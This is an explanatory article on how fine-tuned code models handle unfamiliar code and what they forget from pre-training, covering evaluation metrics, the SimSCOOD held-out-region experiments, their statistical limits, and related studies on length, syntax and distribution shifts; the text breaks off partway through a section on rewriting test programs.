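# How fine-tuned code models fail on unfamiliar code, and what they forget from pre-training

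## What happens when a code model is fine-tuned, and what counts as unfamiliar code?

A code model is a neural network that reads or writes source code. Developers use code models to turn descriptions into programs, repair bugs, find security holes and translate between programming languages. A model is usually pre-trained on a very large body of mostly unlabelled code and text, then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a much smaller dataset for a particular task. The smaller dataset rarely covers all the kinds of code the model will be used on, and a model that does well on code resembling its fine-tuning data can do badly on other code. Researchers often suspect that fine-tuning may make the model forget things it learned in pre-training and still needs. This is hard to test, partly because "unfamiliar code" covers several different situations.

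### Predicting tokens, twice

Before a model processes code, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are common fragments such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a variable name. How it splits the text affects how many tokens the model has to process. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built Codex, an early code model, from the language model GPT-3. OpenAI added tokens for runs of spaces, which reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

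Pre-training consists of guessing tokens. In its commonest form the model receives the beginning of a file and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss. For a sequence of N tokens, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, write it as

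L = − Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, N.

With natural logarithms, a token that the model assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. The correct tokens are already in the text, so nobody has to label it.

Fine-tuning a model to write code usually keeps this loss and changes the data. Each example is now a pair, such as an English comment and the Java method that implements it, and the loss is summed over the method's tokens, given the comment. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pre-training datasets. Weyssow, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Usage of Continual Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, pre-trained models on more than 9 million Java methods, then fine-tuned them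 on five datasets of 13,448 to 47,213 methods each.

Pre-training and fine-tuning differ partly in scale. Chen and colleagues described training GPT models on 159 GB of Python as fine-tuning, though training of that size is closer to a second pre-training. They found that starting from a pre-trained language model sped up convergence but gave no better results than training from scratch. They suspected that the Python dataset was too large for the earlier training to matter.

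Fine-tuning also makes a model less likely to produce tokens that the dataset leaves out. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on Java methods that never contain the keyword `else`. The pre-trained model gives `else` a substantial probability after the closing brace of an `if` block, but in every fine-tuning example some other token follows. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising the probability of that token lowers the rest. The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong token's raw score equals the probability the model currently gives that token, so training pushes the score of `else` down hardest where the model gave it the highest probability.

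### Encoders, decoders and the part that starts from nothing

An encoder reads the whole input at once and turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects the tokens on both sides. During pre-training, it learns to predict hidden tokens from the rest. This design suits tasks that involve judging code, such as deciding whether a function is vulnerable. A decoder works from left to right, predicting each token from the ones before it, so its pre-training already trains it to generate text. An encoder-decoder combines the two. For example, the encoder reads a buggy method and the decoder writes the repaired one.

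An encoder-only model needs a decoder to generate code. For *CodeXGLUE*, a benchmark of ten tasks, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) attached a six-layer decoder with random initial weights to CodeBERT, an encoder with 125 million weights. Such a decoder learns everything from the fine-tuning data. If those data contain no `else`, the decoder has never learned to write one, so its later failure to write one is not evidence of forgetting.

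Adding new parts to a model can also make it less stable. Weyssow and colleagues added an untrained output layer to an encoder and compared it with a decoder of similar size. They fine-tuned both models to predict calls to security-related programming interfaces (APIs), then fine-tuned them once more on different APIs. The encoder's accuracy on the security calls fell from 58.37% to 32.94%, while the decoder's fell from 60.93% to 57.66%. Weyssow and colleagues attribute the encoder's larger drop to the untrained layer, which is plausible, though the two models also differ in other ways.

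### The tasks, and why a right answer can score zero

Much of the research on fine-tuned code models uses the datasets that Lu and colleagues collected. Five of their tasks matter most here.

| Task | Input and output | Fine-tuning examples | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code generation | English comment and surrounding class → Java method | 100,000 | Exact match, BLEU, CodeBLEU |
| Program repair ("code refinement") | Buggy Java method → fixed method | 46,680 short, 52,364 medium | Exact match, BLEU, CodeBLEU |
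| Defect detection | C function → vulnerable or not | About 21,900 | Accuracy |
| Code search | English query → matching Python function | 251,820 | Mean reciprocal rank |
| Translation | Java method → C# method, or the reverse | About 10,300 | Exact match, BLEU, CodeBLEU |

Accuracy is the share of right verdicts. Mean reciprocal rank gives 1 when the right function comes first in the list of results, 1/2 when it comes second, and so on, averaged over queries. Scoring written code is harder. Exact match counts the outputs that are identical, token for token, to a reference program. Take a request for the larger of two numbers, with this reference:

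```java
int larger(int a, int b) {
    if (a > b) {
        return a;
    } else {
        return b;
    }
}
```

and suppose the model writes:

```java
int larger(int a, int b) {
    if (a > b) {
        return a;
    }
    return b;
}
```

The two methods return the same value for every input, but the second scores zero on exact match. A model that has stopped writing `else` can often write equivalent code without it, and exact match will count that code as a failure every time.

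Sometimes the generated code is actually wrong. In *SimSCOOD*, Hajipour, Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Code Llama, a decoder with 13 billion weights, on Java methods without `else`, then asked it for a method that tells whether an Android view runs from right to left. The reference method first checks the Android version and, in its `else` branch, returns false for old versions. The model's method omitted the check, so it would break on those versions. Exact match gives this method the same score as the harmless rewrite above.

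BLEU, a measure from machine translation, gives partial credit. It counts the short runs of tokens that the output shares with the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, show how this misleads: a function meant to return the mean of an array, but returning the wrong variable, scores 95.47 out of 100. Their alternative is a weighted sum of four parts:

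CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · keyword-weighted BLEU + γ · syntax-tree match + δ · data-flow match.

The second part gives keywords five times the weight of other tokens. The third compares the grammatical structure of the parsed programs, and the fourth compares data flow, meaning where each variable gets its value. The data-flow comparison detects the wrong variable, but each part has a weight of 0.25 in the worked examples, so even a complete mismatch in data flow lowers the score by only 25 points.

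Overlap scores are more misleading for program repair, because most of a buggy method is already correct. Hajipour and colleagues point out that copying the input unchanged scores about as well on BLEU as the best models do. GraphCodeBERT, an encoder they fine-tuned for repair, reached a BLEU of 90.93 but exactly matched the reference only 10.74% of the time. They therefore rely on exact match, which is strict but counts an unchanged buggy method as wrong.

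The remaining option is to run the code. Chen and colleagues generate n programs for a problem, count the c that pass all its unit tests, and estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The result is then averaged over problems. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain share of programs that pass. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written problems at pass@1. Both versions of `larger` would pass. The price is that someone must write tests and provide an environment in which the code runs, and a program can still pass a handful of tests (7.7 per problem on average in that benchmark) and be wrong elsewhere.

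Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) tested code translation on randomly generated programs that compute checksums as they run, and also found that BLEU was unrelated to whether the translation behaved like the original. Low exact match on unfamiliar code is therefore weaker evidence that programs are broken than it first appears, and high BLEU is hardly evidence that they work.

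### Unfamiliar to which stage of training?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls samples that follow the training distribution in-distribution and those that deviate from it out-of-distribution. But a fine-tuned model has two training distributions, one from pre-training and one from fine-tuning. In research on fine-tuning, "out-of-distribution" usually means different from the fine-tuning data, whether or not the pre-training data included similar code. This leaves three cases to distinguish.

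**Some code is absent from fine-tuning but common in pre-training**, as in the `else` example. Any model pre-trained on ordinary Java has seen the keyword many times, and only the company's dataset lacks it. Hajipour and colleagues create such cases by removing all examples with a chosen property from the fine-tuning data and then testing on those examples. Methods with `else` make up about 3% of their text-to-code data. They say that their models had seen similar code in pre-training, which is almost certainly true for a basic keyword but more of an assumption for a rarer kind of function.

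Code can also be unfamiliar because it is absent from both the pre-training and the fine-tuning data. To make `else` unfamiliar in this way, one would have to pre-train a model on Java with every `else` removed. Weyssow and colleagues did the equivalent with APIs. They excluded every method that used the chosen APIs from the pre-training data, and they trained from scratch because existing models such as CodeBERT might already have seen those APIs. Their decoder then predicted the right call 72.88% of the time on familiar code and 40.82% of the time on the unseen APIs. Forgetting cannot explain this gap, because the model had not yet been fine-tuned. The model could still predict some unseen calls, probably because new APIs reuse old words and patterns.

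Truly unfamiliar inputs are difficult to construct for today's models because, as *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes, it is hard to say what lies outside the distribution of a massively pre-trained model. Its experiments begin instead with a small model trained from scratch on simple stories without typos, and the researchers then add typos to the stories. For code, the natural candidates are private libraries and APIs released after the pre-training data was collected.

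The same code elements can appear in both the fine-tuning data and later requests, but **in different proportions**. Suppose 3% of the company's fine-tuning methods contain `else`, but 30% of the methods its programmers later request need one. The model has seen `else` before, but its estimate of how often `else` occurs is too low. Shi, Chen and colleagues study five shifts, including one of this kind, a change in how often identifiers and other tokens occur. Frequencies can also differ between developers, or between older and newer code, without anything new appearing.

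Forgetting can be revealed only when pre-training supplied the knowledge and fine-tuning left it out. If code was absent from both stages, the model never learned it, so a failure there is a failure to generalise. If only the proportions differ, the model kept learning the property during fine-tuning. A mistake with `else` might then come from too few examples, from having learned the company's frequencies quite accurately, or from a loss of older knowledge, and these causes cannot be distinguished by the score alone.

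Even if `else` never appears in the fine-tuning data, the model may or may not forget it. The model may still store how `else` works and have learned only that answers to this task don't contain it. Researchers call this recoverable loss of behaviour "suppression". A convincing test of forgetting also needs a score from before fine-tuning, to show that the model had the ability.

### Two losses under one name

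Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Shi, Xu and colleagues call it "vertical" when a model loses general knowledge as it moves from broad pre-training to a narrow task, and "horizontal" when it loses earlier tasks as it learns a series of them. If the company's model can no longer write `else`, the forgetting may be vertical. If the company fine-tunes the model for repair and then for translation, and its repairs get worse, the forgetting is horizontal.

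Measuring vertical forgetting, the loss of pre-training knowledge, requires the pre-trained model's score as a baseline, while measuring horizontal forgetting, the loss of an earlier fine-tuning task, requires the score straight after that task. Weyssow and colleagues use the second baseline. When their encoder had to generate complete API usages, it exactly matched 40.79% of the security examples just after fine-tuning on that domain, and 18.05% after three further rounds on other domains. This is severe forgetting, but the APIs had never appeared in pre-training, so the figures don't measure how much pre-training knowledge a single round of fine-tuning destroys.

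Studies disagree about how much larger and more recent models forget when they are fine-tuned. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut scores for general abilities, such as following instructions, by 33.2 percentage points on average. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that low learning rates, which adjust the model only slightly at each step, cause little forgetting, while aggressive settings can cause a great deal for a similar gain on the new task. Measurements of forgetting are therefore hard to interpret without the training settings.

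### From labelled pairs to records of agents at work

The models in CodeXGLUE had about 125 million weights and learned from pairs, such as a comment and a method or a bug and its fix. Researchers still study models of that generation, and Shi, Chen and colleagues included CodeBERT in their November 2026 experiments. Practitioners have moved on to coding agents, which are large models that work on a whole repository over many steps. They are fine-tuned on trajectories, which record an agent's reasoning and actions as it explores files, edits them and runs tests, along with the final change.

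*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes a model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned first on 300,000 trajectories produced without code execution and then on 13,000 produced with it. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 124 billion weights on 1,500 coding trajectories from 300 software issues. The model resolved 42.82% of the issues in SWE-bench Pro, a test built from real repositories. Models are still trained to predict recorded tokens, but with refinements. *SWE-Lego* (2026), for instance, excludes an agent's mistaken steps from the loss so that the model does not learn to repeat them.

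The same distinctions apply to agents. SWE-HERO was fine-tuned only on trajectories from Python projects, but it resolved 44.1% of issues in a test covering other languages, which were presumably common in its pre-training. It resolved 62.2% on a Python test, but the two tests contain different problems, so the gap does not measure how much performance drops outside Python.

Training on trajectories also introduces distribution shifts that training on labelled pairs did not. Li and colleagues trained a model on records in which the agent had read advice drawn from earlier attempts. It scored 2.78 points lower on SWE-bench Pro than a model trained on ordinary records, apparently because the advice was missing at test time. Forgetting also remains a concern. *PG-SFT* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on trajectories can improve performance on the target workflow while altering the model's earlier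 abilities, and describes retention in agent fine-tuning as largely unexplored.

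## What fails when programs of one length, syntax or meaning are held out of fine-tuning?

SimSCOOD (Hajipour and colleagues, first posted in 2022 and published in final form in 2024) directly tests how a model copes with a gap in its fine-tuning data by creating the gap on purpose. Testing on a second dataset from another source would give results that are harder to interpret, because the true distribution of programs is unknown. Nobody could say how far the two datasets overlap, and a lower score might come from any of the differences between them.

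### Cutting a region out of the data

Hajipour and colleagues describe code as a joint distribution q(p₁, …, pₙ). Each p is a property of a program, such as its number of tokens or whether it contains `else`. To hold out a region, they pick a set of unwanted properties, P̃, and apply a rule to every example x, where P(x) stands for the properties that x has:

f(x) = 1 if P(x) ∉ P̃, and f(x) = 0 if P(x) ∈ P̃.

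Only examples with f(x) = 1 go into the fine-tuning data, which in practice means deleting every example with the property. The rule borrows from rejection sampling, a statistical method that draws from one distribution by filtering draws from another. The fine-tuned model is then tested on the examples in the dataset's separate test set that have the property.

For text-to-code generation they used CONCODE, a dataset built from Java methods and their comments in about 33,000 GitHub repositories (Iyer, Konstas and colleagues, 2018, *Mapping Language to Code in Programmatic Context*). For program repair they used the medium-length set of bug fixes. Each held-out region makes up about 3% of the fine-tuning data, or roughly 3,000 examples in text-to-code and 1,570 in repair. Because the model still trains on the other 97%, the smaller dataset cannot explain a large fall in the score.

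Hajipour and colleagues decide whether an example has the held-out property by checking the program the model should write in text-to-code, and the buggy input in repair. A repair model fine-tuned without any `while` loops therefore gets one in its input at test time, and often only needs to copy it.

The score is relative exact match. If a model exactly matches 20% of a region's references after fine-tuning on all the data, and 5% after fine-tuning without that region, its relative exact match is 25%. The division is meant to separate the effect of the missing data from the difficulty of the region.

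### Length, syntax and meaning

To test length, Hajipour and colleagues rank programs by number of tokens and hold out five bands, one at a time: the shortest 3%, the longest 3%, and three interior bands that begin at the 24th, 48th and 72nd percentiles. When an interior band is held out, the model still trains on both shorter and longer programs and has to interpolate, but it has to extrapolate when the shortest or longest programs are held out.

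For syntax, they parse each program into a syntax tree and look for elements that occur in about 3% of the data. In text-to-code, the five elements are `else`, floating-point types, unary expressions such as `!found`, array access and the value `true`. In repair, the five are `while` loops, the type `long`, array creation, `break` and the comparison `>=`.

Meaning is harder to hold out because the datasets have no tests or labels showing what each program does. Hajipour and colleagues approximate it with the encoder of CodeT5+, a model with 770 million weights. The encoder turns each token into 1,024 numbers, and averaging these over the tokens gives one vector per program. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, reduces each vector to 50 numbers while preserving at least 80% of the variance. K-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector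 to the nearest of K centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing, then sorts the programs into 35 clusters, which hold 2.9% of the data on average. The researchers pick five clusters at random and hold out each in turn. The text-to-code clusters include setters (methods that store a value in a field), getters that return a string, and methods that join strings.

Each of the 15 regions needs its own fine-tuning run for every model and task, plus a second run for the few-data setting. Full fine-tuning of the 13-billion-weight Code Llama would have taken too much compute, so Hajipour and colleagues tuned it only with LoRA. The full fine-tuning results come from three small models, GraphCodeBERT (125 million weights), CodeT5 (220 million) and CodeT5+.

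### What the models lost

The table gives relative exact match in percent after full fine-tuning. In each cell, the first number is the score with the whole region removed and the second is the score with half of it returned.

| Task and model | Interior lengths | Extreme lengths | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code, CodeT5 | 53.92 → 86.56 | 0.00 → 28.56 | 16.46 → 93.90 | 31.90 → 37.56 |
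| Text-to-code, CodeT5+ | 49.65 → 76.40 | 5.00 → 77.38 | 47.95 → 67.21 | 39.69 → 66.04 |
| Repair, GraphCodeBERT | 82.91 → 86.52 | 37.82 → 90.15 | 1.30 → 75.42 | 60.38 → 76.45 |
| Repair, CodeT5 | 84.10 → 85.48 | 48.95 → 57.30 | 10.23 → 83.08 | 77.41 → 83.63 |
| Repair, CodeT5+ | 80.70 → 93.28 | 73.44 → 79.56 | 21.41 → 72.83 | 73.65 → 85.30 |

Every model did worse in every kind of held-out region. In text-to-code, scores fell most when the shortest and longest programs were held out. CodeT5's 0.00% is an average over both groups, so it matched no reference in either. Its failure on the shortest methods is more surprising than its failure on the longest, since the shortest are presumably the simplest in the dataset. A model fine-tuned only on longer ones may well add a statement that doesn't belong.

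Repair models did much better than text-to-code models on unfamiliar lengths and meanings, probably because most of a repaired method is copied from the buggy one. Hajipour and colleagues say the difference arises because text-to-code models have to map English to unfamiliar kinds of program. Neither explanation fits the results for syntax, where repair models did worse than text-to-code models even though the buggy method usually contained the missing element. GraphCodeBERT is a special case because its decoder started from random weights and had never been trained to generate a `while`. But CodeT5 and CodeT5+ had pre-trained decoders and still kept only 10% and 21% of their baselines.

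Hajipour and colleagues print failed outputs that illustrate the errors behind such scores, including two from Code Llama tuned with LoRA. In the first, the model had to repair a method that uses a `while` loop to join an array's contents into a string. It had not seen `while` in fine-tuning, and its version was clearly wrong, with no loop and no use of the array. In the second, from the longest 3% of programs, the model had to write a method from the comment "Does this nodetest pass using the specified nodetester instance?" The reference loops over the nodes of a document and passes each to a tester, while the model wrote a shorter method that builds a string. This output is also wrong, but a person given that comment might not have guessed the reference either. Such an example is weak evidence about the effect of the missing data unless the model fine-tuned on everything gets it right.

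### Why gaps inside the range do the least damage

Held-out programs of intermediate length were the easiest in every row of the table, though for CodeT5+ in text-to-code the lead over held-out syntax was under two points. Hajipour and colleagues had expected this. A program in the middle band has neighbours a token or two shorter or longer, built from the same statements, so the model doesn't have to write tokens it never wrote in fine-tuning or stop far from where other programs stopped.

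When the shortest or longest programs are held out of fine-tuning, the model has to end those programs at lengths outside the range it was fine-tuned on. *On the Generalizability of Transformer Models to Code Completions of Different Lengths* (Cooper, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Newman and colleagues on why this can fail. A model that learns to predict the end of a sequence comes to group its internal states by length, and in some of those groups the end marker becomes the most probable next token. A model fine-tuned without long programs could therefore learn to finish early.

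The text-to-code models still lose half of their exact matches when the held-out lengths fall between lengths seen in fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that removing every method in a length band also removes most examples of some short code pattern. CONCODE methods average only 26.3 tokens, so a band containing 3% of them can be very narrow, perhaps a single length. A plain getter such as `String function() { return name; }` always has nine tokens when each word and punctuation mark counts as one.

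The same overlap affects the other dimensions. Methods with `else` are longer than average and contain an `if`, and setters are nearly all short and alike. Because the rule deletes whole programs, removing one property also removes others that tend to occur with it. A low score for `else` is therefore only partly due to the keyword, since the other properties of those programs also contribute.

### Putting some of the data back

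In the few-data setting, Hajipour and colleagues returned half of the held-out region, about 1.5% of the fine-tuning data, and most of the loss disappeared. On syntax in text-to-code, CodeT5 rose from 16% to 94% of its baseline. On extreme lengths, CodeT5+ rose from 5% of its baseline to 65% with a quarter of the region returned (some 750 examples), 77% with half and 94% with three quarters. In repair, its score on syntax rose from 21% to 58%, 73% and 84% with the same three amounts returned.

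CodeT5's fast recovery could be ordinary learning, so it is not good evidence that the model already had the knowledge. GraphCodeBERT's decoder had no pre-training, yet it climbed from 1% to 75% on syntax with fewer than 800 examples per element. Its encoder already knew these elements, so the model was not quite learning from nothing, but a few hundred examples were evidently enough to teach the decoder to write `while`.

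Performance recovered poorly in some regions. CodeT5 gained less than six points on held-out meanings in text-to-code and stayed below 30% on extreme lengths. Even so, a few hundred examples of a rare kind of program are worth collecting for a fine-tuning dataset, though knowing which kinds are missing is harder than collecting them.

### How much can sixty programs show?

CONCODE's test set has 2,000 examples, so a region covering 3% of them has about 60. CodeT5 fine-tuned on all the data gets an exact match on 22.15% of the whole test set. At that rate, it would get about 13 of the 60 right, and this baseline counts as 100%. One more or one fewer correct answer therefore changes the relative score by about 7.5 points.

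Because the published figures are averages over regions, one answer moves them by only 1.5 points for syntax or meaning (five regions each), 2.5 points for interior lengths (three) and 3.8 points for extreme lengths (two). But chance can change several answers at once. If a model has an independent chance of one half of keeping each of the baseline's 13 correct answers, the number it keeps has a standard deviation of √(13 × ½ × ½) ≈ 1.8 answers, or 14 points in a single region. The standard deviation falls to about 8 points for an average over three regions and about 6 for an average over five. CodeT5's four-point lead over CodeT5+ on interior lengths could therefore easily be due to chance, while the 54-point gap between CodeT5's interior and extreme lengths is hard to explain that way.

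That calculation assumes every region is about as easy as the whole test set, which is unlikely. Hajipour and colleagues don't report exact match for each region's baseline, but they report BLEU. With all the data available, CodeT5 scored 47.79 on interior lengths and 48.48 on the meaning clusters, but only 24.08 on extreme lengths and 27.01 on syntax. BLEU is a poor guide to correctness, as the previous section explained, but differences of that size suggest the baseline had far fewer than 13 correct answers in some regions. If it had three, each would account for 33 points, so CodeT5's 0.00% may reflect the loss of only a handful of answers.

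The repair results are more reliable. The test set has 6,545 examples, so a region has about 196, and CodeT5's overall exact match of 14.43% would give a baseline of 28 correct answers. Each correct answer therefore adds about 3.5 points to a region's score. The low scores here also reflect small counts. If the regional baselines resemble the overall one, GraphCodeBERT's 1.30% on syntax amounts to one or two correct answers across all five elements.

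A few scores are above 100%, meaning that the model scored higher with some of the relevant examples missing than with all of them. CodeT5 tuned with LoRA reached 103.79% when half of the programs of interior lengths were put back into the fine-tuning data, but one or two extra correct answers would produce that figure. CodeT5+ similarly reached 101.72% on extreme lengths.

The tables have no error bars, and the usual ones, based on the central limit theorem, would not have been adequate. They treat an average over many examples as normally distributed, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that they are usually far too narrow on test sets below a few hundred items. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian and other methods that suit small samples. Other researchers cannot easily add such error bars now, because the public repository of Hajipour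 and colleagues contains a single commit, with the code and data marked as under construction.

### Do the clusters stand for meaning?

To check the clustering, Hajipour and colleagues read 20 programs from each of five clusters and gave each cluster a label, such as "property setter functions". They acknowledge that they did not measure how well the clusters separate programs by meaning.

In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that turn code into vectors. They checked whether each program's ten nearest neighbours included a solution to the same problem in another programming language, and whether they included another program by the same author. Models that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with a correlation of −0.932. UniXcoder, a 2022 model with 125 million weights, found a solution to the same problem for 12.6% of programs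 and another program by the same author for 88.8%. Its vectors evidently reflect how a program is written far more than what it does.

CodeT5+ was not among the 14 models, and matching programs across languages is harder than grouping Java methods. CONCODE also hides some of an author's style, since Iyer and colleagues renamed every method to `function` and every argument to `arg0`, `arg1` and so on. So the clusters may well be better than UniXcoder's result suggests. But their labels read like names of templates, which reflect form as much as meaning.

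Holding out one cluster can also leave similar methods in the fine-tuning data. Iyer and colleagues count 16.74% of CONCODE's methods as getters. If the cluster of string getters has a typical size of about 3%, most getters remain in the fine-tuning data, including those that return numbers or objects. The model then has to apply a familiar pattern to another type, which is a much easier test than an unfamiliar kind of function.

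### Right answers that count as wrong

*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) treats exact match as a lower limit on performance, since it can miss correct programs. When Iyer and colleagues read 100 outputs of their 2018 model, they found 11 exact matches, 2 programs that were equivalent to the reference but not identical, and 16 that differed from it by a token or two. In one case, the request was to empty a list of violations. The reference created a new list, while the model called `violations.clear()`, which Iyer and colleagues considered cleaner.

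For syntax, the penalty probably changes when a region is removed, because a model that avoids `else` loses credit even for its correct rewrites. If the penalty stayed the same, it would largely cancel out of the relative score. The size of this effect must depend on the syntax element. A programmer can replace `while` with `for`, or `a >= b` with `b <= a`, but can't avoid `long` in a method that has to return one. The published averages mix both kinds of element, so they can't be used to distinguish models that write wrong programs from models that write correct ones in another form. Running the programs would settle this, but neither dataset comes with tests.

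### Larger tests and larger models

The evidence is better for length. Cooper and colleagues trained models to fill in 11 missing tokens of a Java statement, using 280,000 examples from short functions (6 to 96 tokens), medium ones (97 to 180) or long ones (181 to 1,024). Each test set had 35,000 examples, so one answer barely changes a score. They compared four ways of encoding token position. With the best encoding, the model trained on long functions filled in the missing tokens exactly in 17.03% of the long test examples, compared with 3.62% for the model trained on short functions. The drop was larger in the other direction. On short functions, the model trained on short functions scored 18.39% and the one trained on long functions scored 1.38%.

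These models had no pre-training, so forgetting can't explain their failures. Stopping too early can't explain them either, because the missing piece always had the same length and only the surrounding function varied. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the only safe approach is to train a model on all the lengths it will meet. Their finding supports the claim that length shifts are damaging in themselves, so a fine-tuned model's trouble with unusual lengths is weak evidence that it has forgotten something from pre-training.

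*SynthCoder* (2025) reports more favourable results for larger models. It further trained two pre-trained code models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to fill in missing code in the middle of a file, using data that contained no C#. On 1,768 C# examples, exact match rose from 61.5% to 64.4% for one model and from 61.9% to 66.6% for the other. Part of the training targeted general faults, such as repeating the code before or after the gap, and avoiding these helps in any language.

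This result is compatible with SimSCOOD because the baselines differ. The baseline here is the model before further training, whereas SimSCOOD compares with a model that was also fine-tuned on the missing region. Training on C# might have raised the C# scores further. But the result shows that a model need not get worse at something left out of fine-tuning, even a whole programming language.

### A world in which every program is known

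With real code, we never know exactly how far a test program is from the training data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) avoids this problem by using a language small enough that all its programs can be listed. Each program is a formula in one variable x, built from at most six operators, which can be the four arithmetic operations, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. Dropping those without enough valid outputs leaves about 7 million distinct programs. The model, a small transformer trained from scratch, receives 1,000 input-output pairs and has to write a formula that produces them. Any formula that fits all the pairs counts as correct, so the model is not penalized for writing a different formula from the expected one.

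Voigt and colleagues place each program in two spaces, one for behaviour and one for structure. For behaviour, they run the program on a fixed set of inputs, standardise the outputs so that only the shape of the curve matters, and reduce the result to 32 numbers with PCA. Unlike the CodeT5+ clusters, this space is based on what programs do when run. For structure, they count small fragments of the syntax tree and compress the counts to 32 numbers.

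Their first experiment changes the proportions of familiar programs. All kinds of program can occur in training and testing, but some more often than others. Voigt and colleagues drew one training set of a million programs evenly across structures, another evenly across behaviours, and a third, the "diverse" set, evenly across groups of programs that compute the same function, keeping the different ways of writing each. They then tested each model on 1,000 unseen programs drawn in each of the three ways. Pass@1, in percent, came out as follows:

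| Training set | Diverse test | Behaviour test | Structure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even across structures | 15.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Even across behaviours | 9.9 | 30.5 | 10.6 |
| Diverse | 19.3 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

The model trained evenly across behaviours did best on its own kind of test and fell to about 10% on the others. Diverse sampling raised those scores to about 19%. Voigt and colleagues emphasise this improvement, but it is measured against the weakest alternative, and the model trained across structures already scored 15.5% on the diverse test. The diverse model also scored more than 11 points lower than the behaviour-trained model on the behaviour test. It is therefore better to train on the programs a model will face if they are known exactly, and to spread the data otherwise.

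The few-data setting of SimSCOOD is the same kind of shift, since the test consists only of programs that are rare in the fine-tuning data. Removing a region altogether corresponds to the second experiment by Voigt and colleagues, which tests programs outside the training range. They find the centre of a space, draw a boundary that encloses 80% of the programs, train inside it and test on both sides. In the behaviour space, pass@1 was 13.1% both inside and outside the boundary. In the structure space, it fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, a relative drop of about 30%. Larger models did better overall, but the gap for structure did not close.

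Voigt and colleagues' models could find formulas for curves unlike any in training as long as the formulas were put together in familiar ways. Hajipour and colleagues found a similar pattern in code repair, with much larger losses on syntax than on meaning. In text-to-code, only CodeT5 fits the pattern, and CodeT5+ did slightly better on syntax than on meaning. The sizes of the losses in the two studies are not comparable, because a model trained inside Voigt and colleagues' boundary has presumably still used every operator and only the combinations are new, whereas a model fine-tuned without `else` has had no practice with the keyword during fine-tuning. Voigt and colleagues' models also lack pre-training and write formulas of at most six operators without reasoning beforehand, so the result may not carry over to current systems.

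Deciding what counts as new is also difficult. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on chains of simple string functions, such as sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels, and tested them on unseen chains. Models that had to give the final output directly often succeeded. But many of the unseen chains did the same thing as a chain in the training data, for instance because two steps can be swapped without changing the result. When Pruthi and colleagues removed all such equivalents from training, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. They argue that a test program counts as unseen only if no training program computes the same thing.

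They found a related effect in Llama 3-8B, a pre-trained model with 8 billion weights. Adding equivalent programs to its fine-tuning data significantly improved how well it predicted the output of code on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The near-zero scores seem at odds with the finding by Voigt and colleagues that their models handled new behaviours as well as familiar ones, but the tasks differ. Pruthi and colleagues ask a model to carry out a chain of steps in one go, whereas Voigt and colleagues ask it to write the steps down.

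By the standard of Pruthi and colleagues, much of SimSCOOD's `else` region counts as seen. A method that returns one value under a condition and another otherwise can be written without `else`, and the fine-tuning data probably still contains plenty of methods written that way. The model lacks practice in writing such methods with `else`, which exact match requires.

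## Which other changes in code do most damage, and can they be detected?

Hajipour and colleagues deleted one kind of program from the fine-tuning data, which shows the damage a single gap does. In practice, the code a model is given usually differs from its fine-tuning data in several ways at once, because other people wrote it, for other projects, in other years. To study such differences, some researchers split existing code by author, date or a similar property, and test the model on the part it did not train on. Others rewrite the test programs to change the tokens or the syntax but not the behaviour.

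### Dividing real code, or rewriting it

*CodeS* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) divides solutions to programming-contest problems to test how models handle different kinds of change. The model reads a program and has to identify which problem it solves, out of 75, 250 or 800 depending on the dataset. The test for new programmers holds out all the solutions by certain people, and the test for time holds out the newest solutions. For a token shift, *CodeS* holds out solutions containing tokens that other solutions to the same problem rarely use. For a syntax shift, it parses every solution into a syntax tree and holds out those whose trees are, on average, farthest from the trees of other solutions to the same problem.

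Rewriting works on one program at a time. Suppose a search engine for code has to find this function:

```python
def mean_price(items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price
    return total / len(items)
```

A token rewrite changes the names and leaves the structure alone:

```python
def mean_price(a):
    b = 0
    for c in a:
        b += c.price
    return b / len(a)
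```

A syntax rewrite keeps the names and changes the loop:

```python
def mean_price(items):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(items):
        total += items[i].price
        i += 1
    return total / len(items)
```

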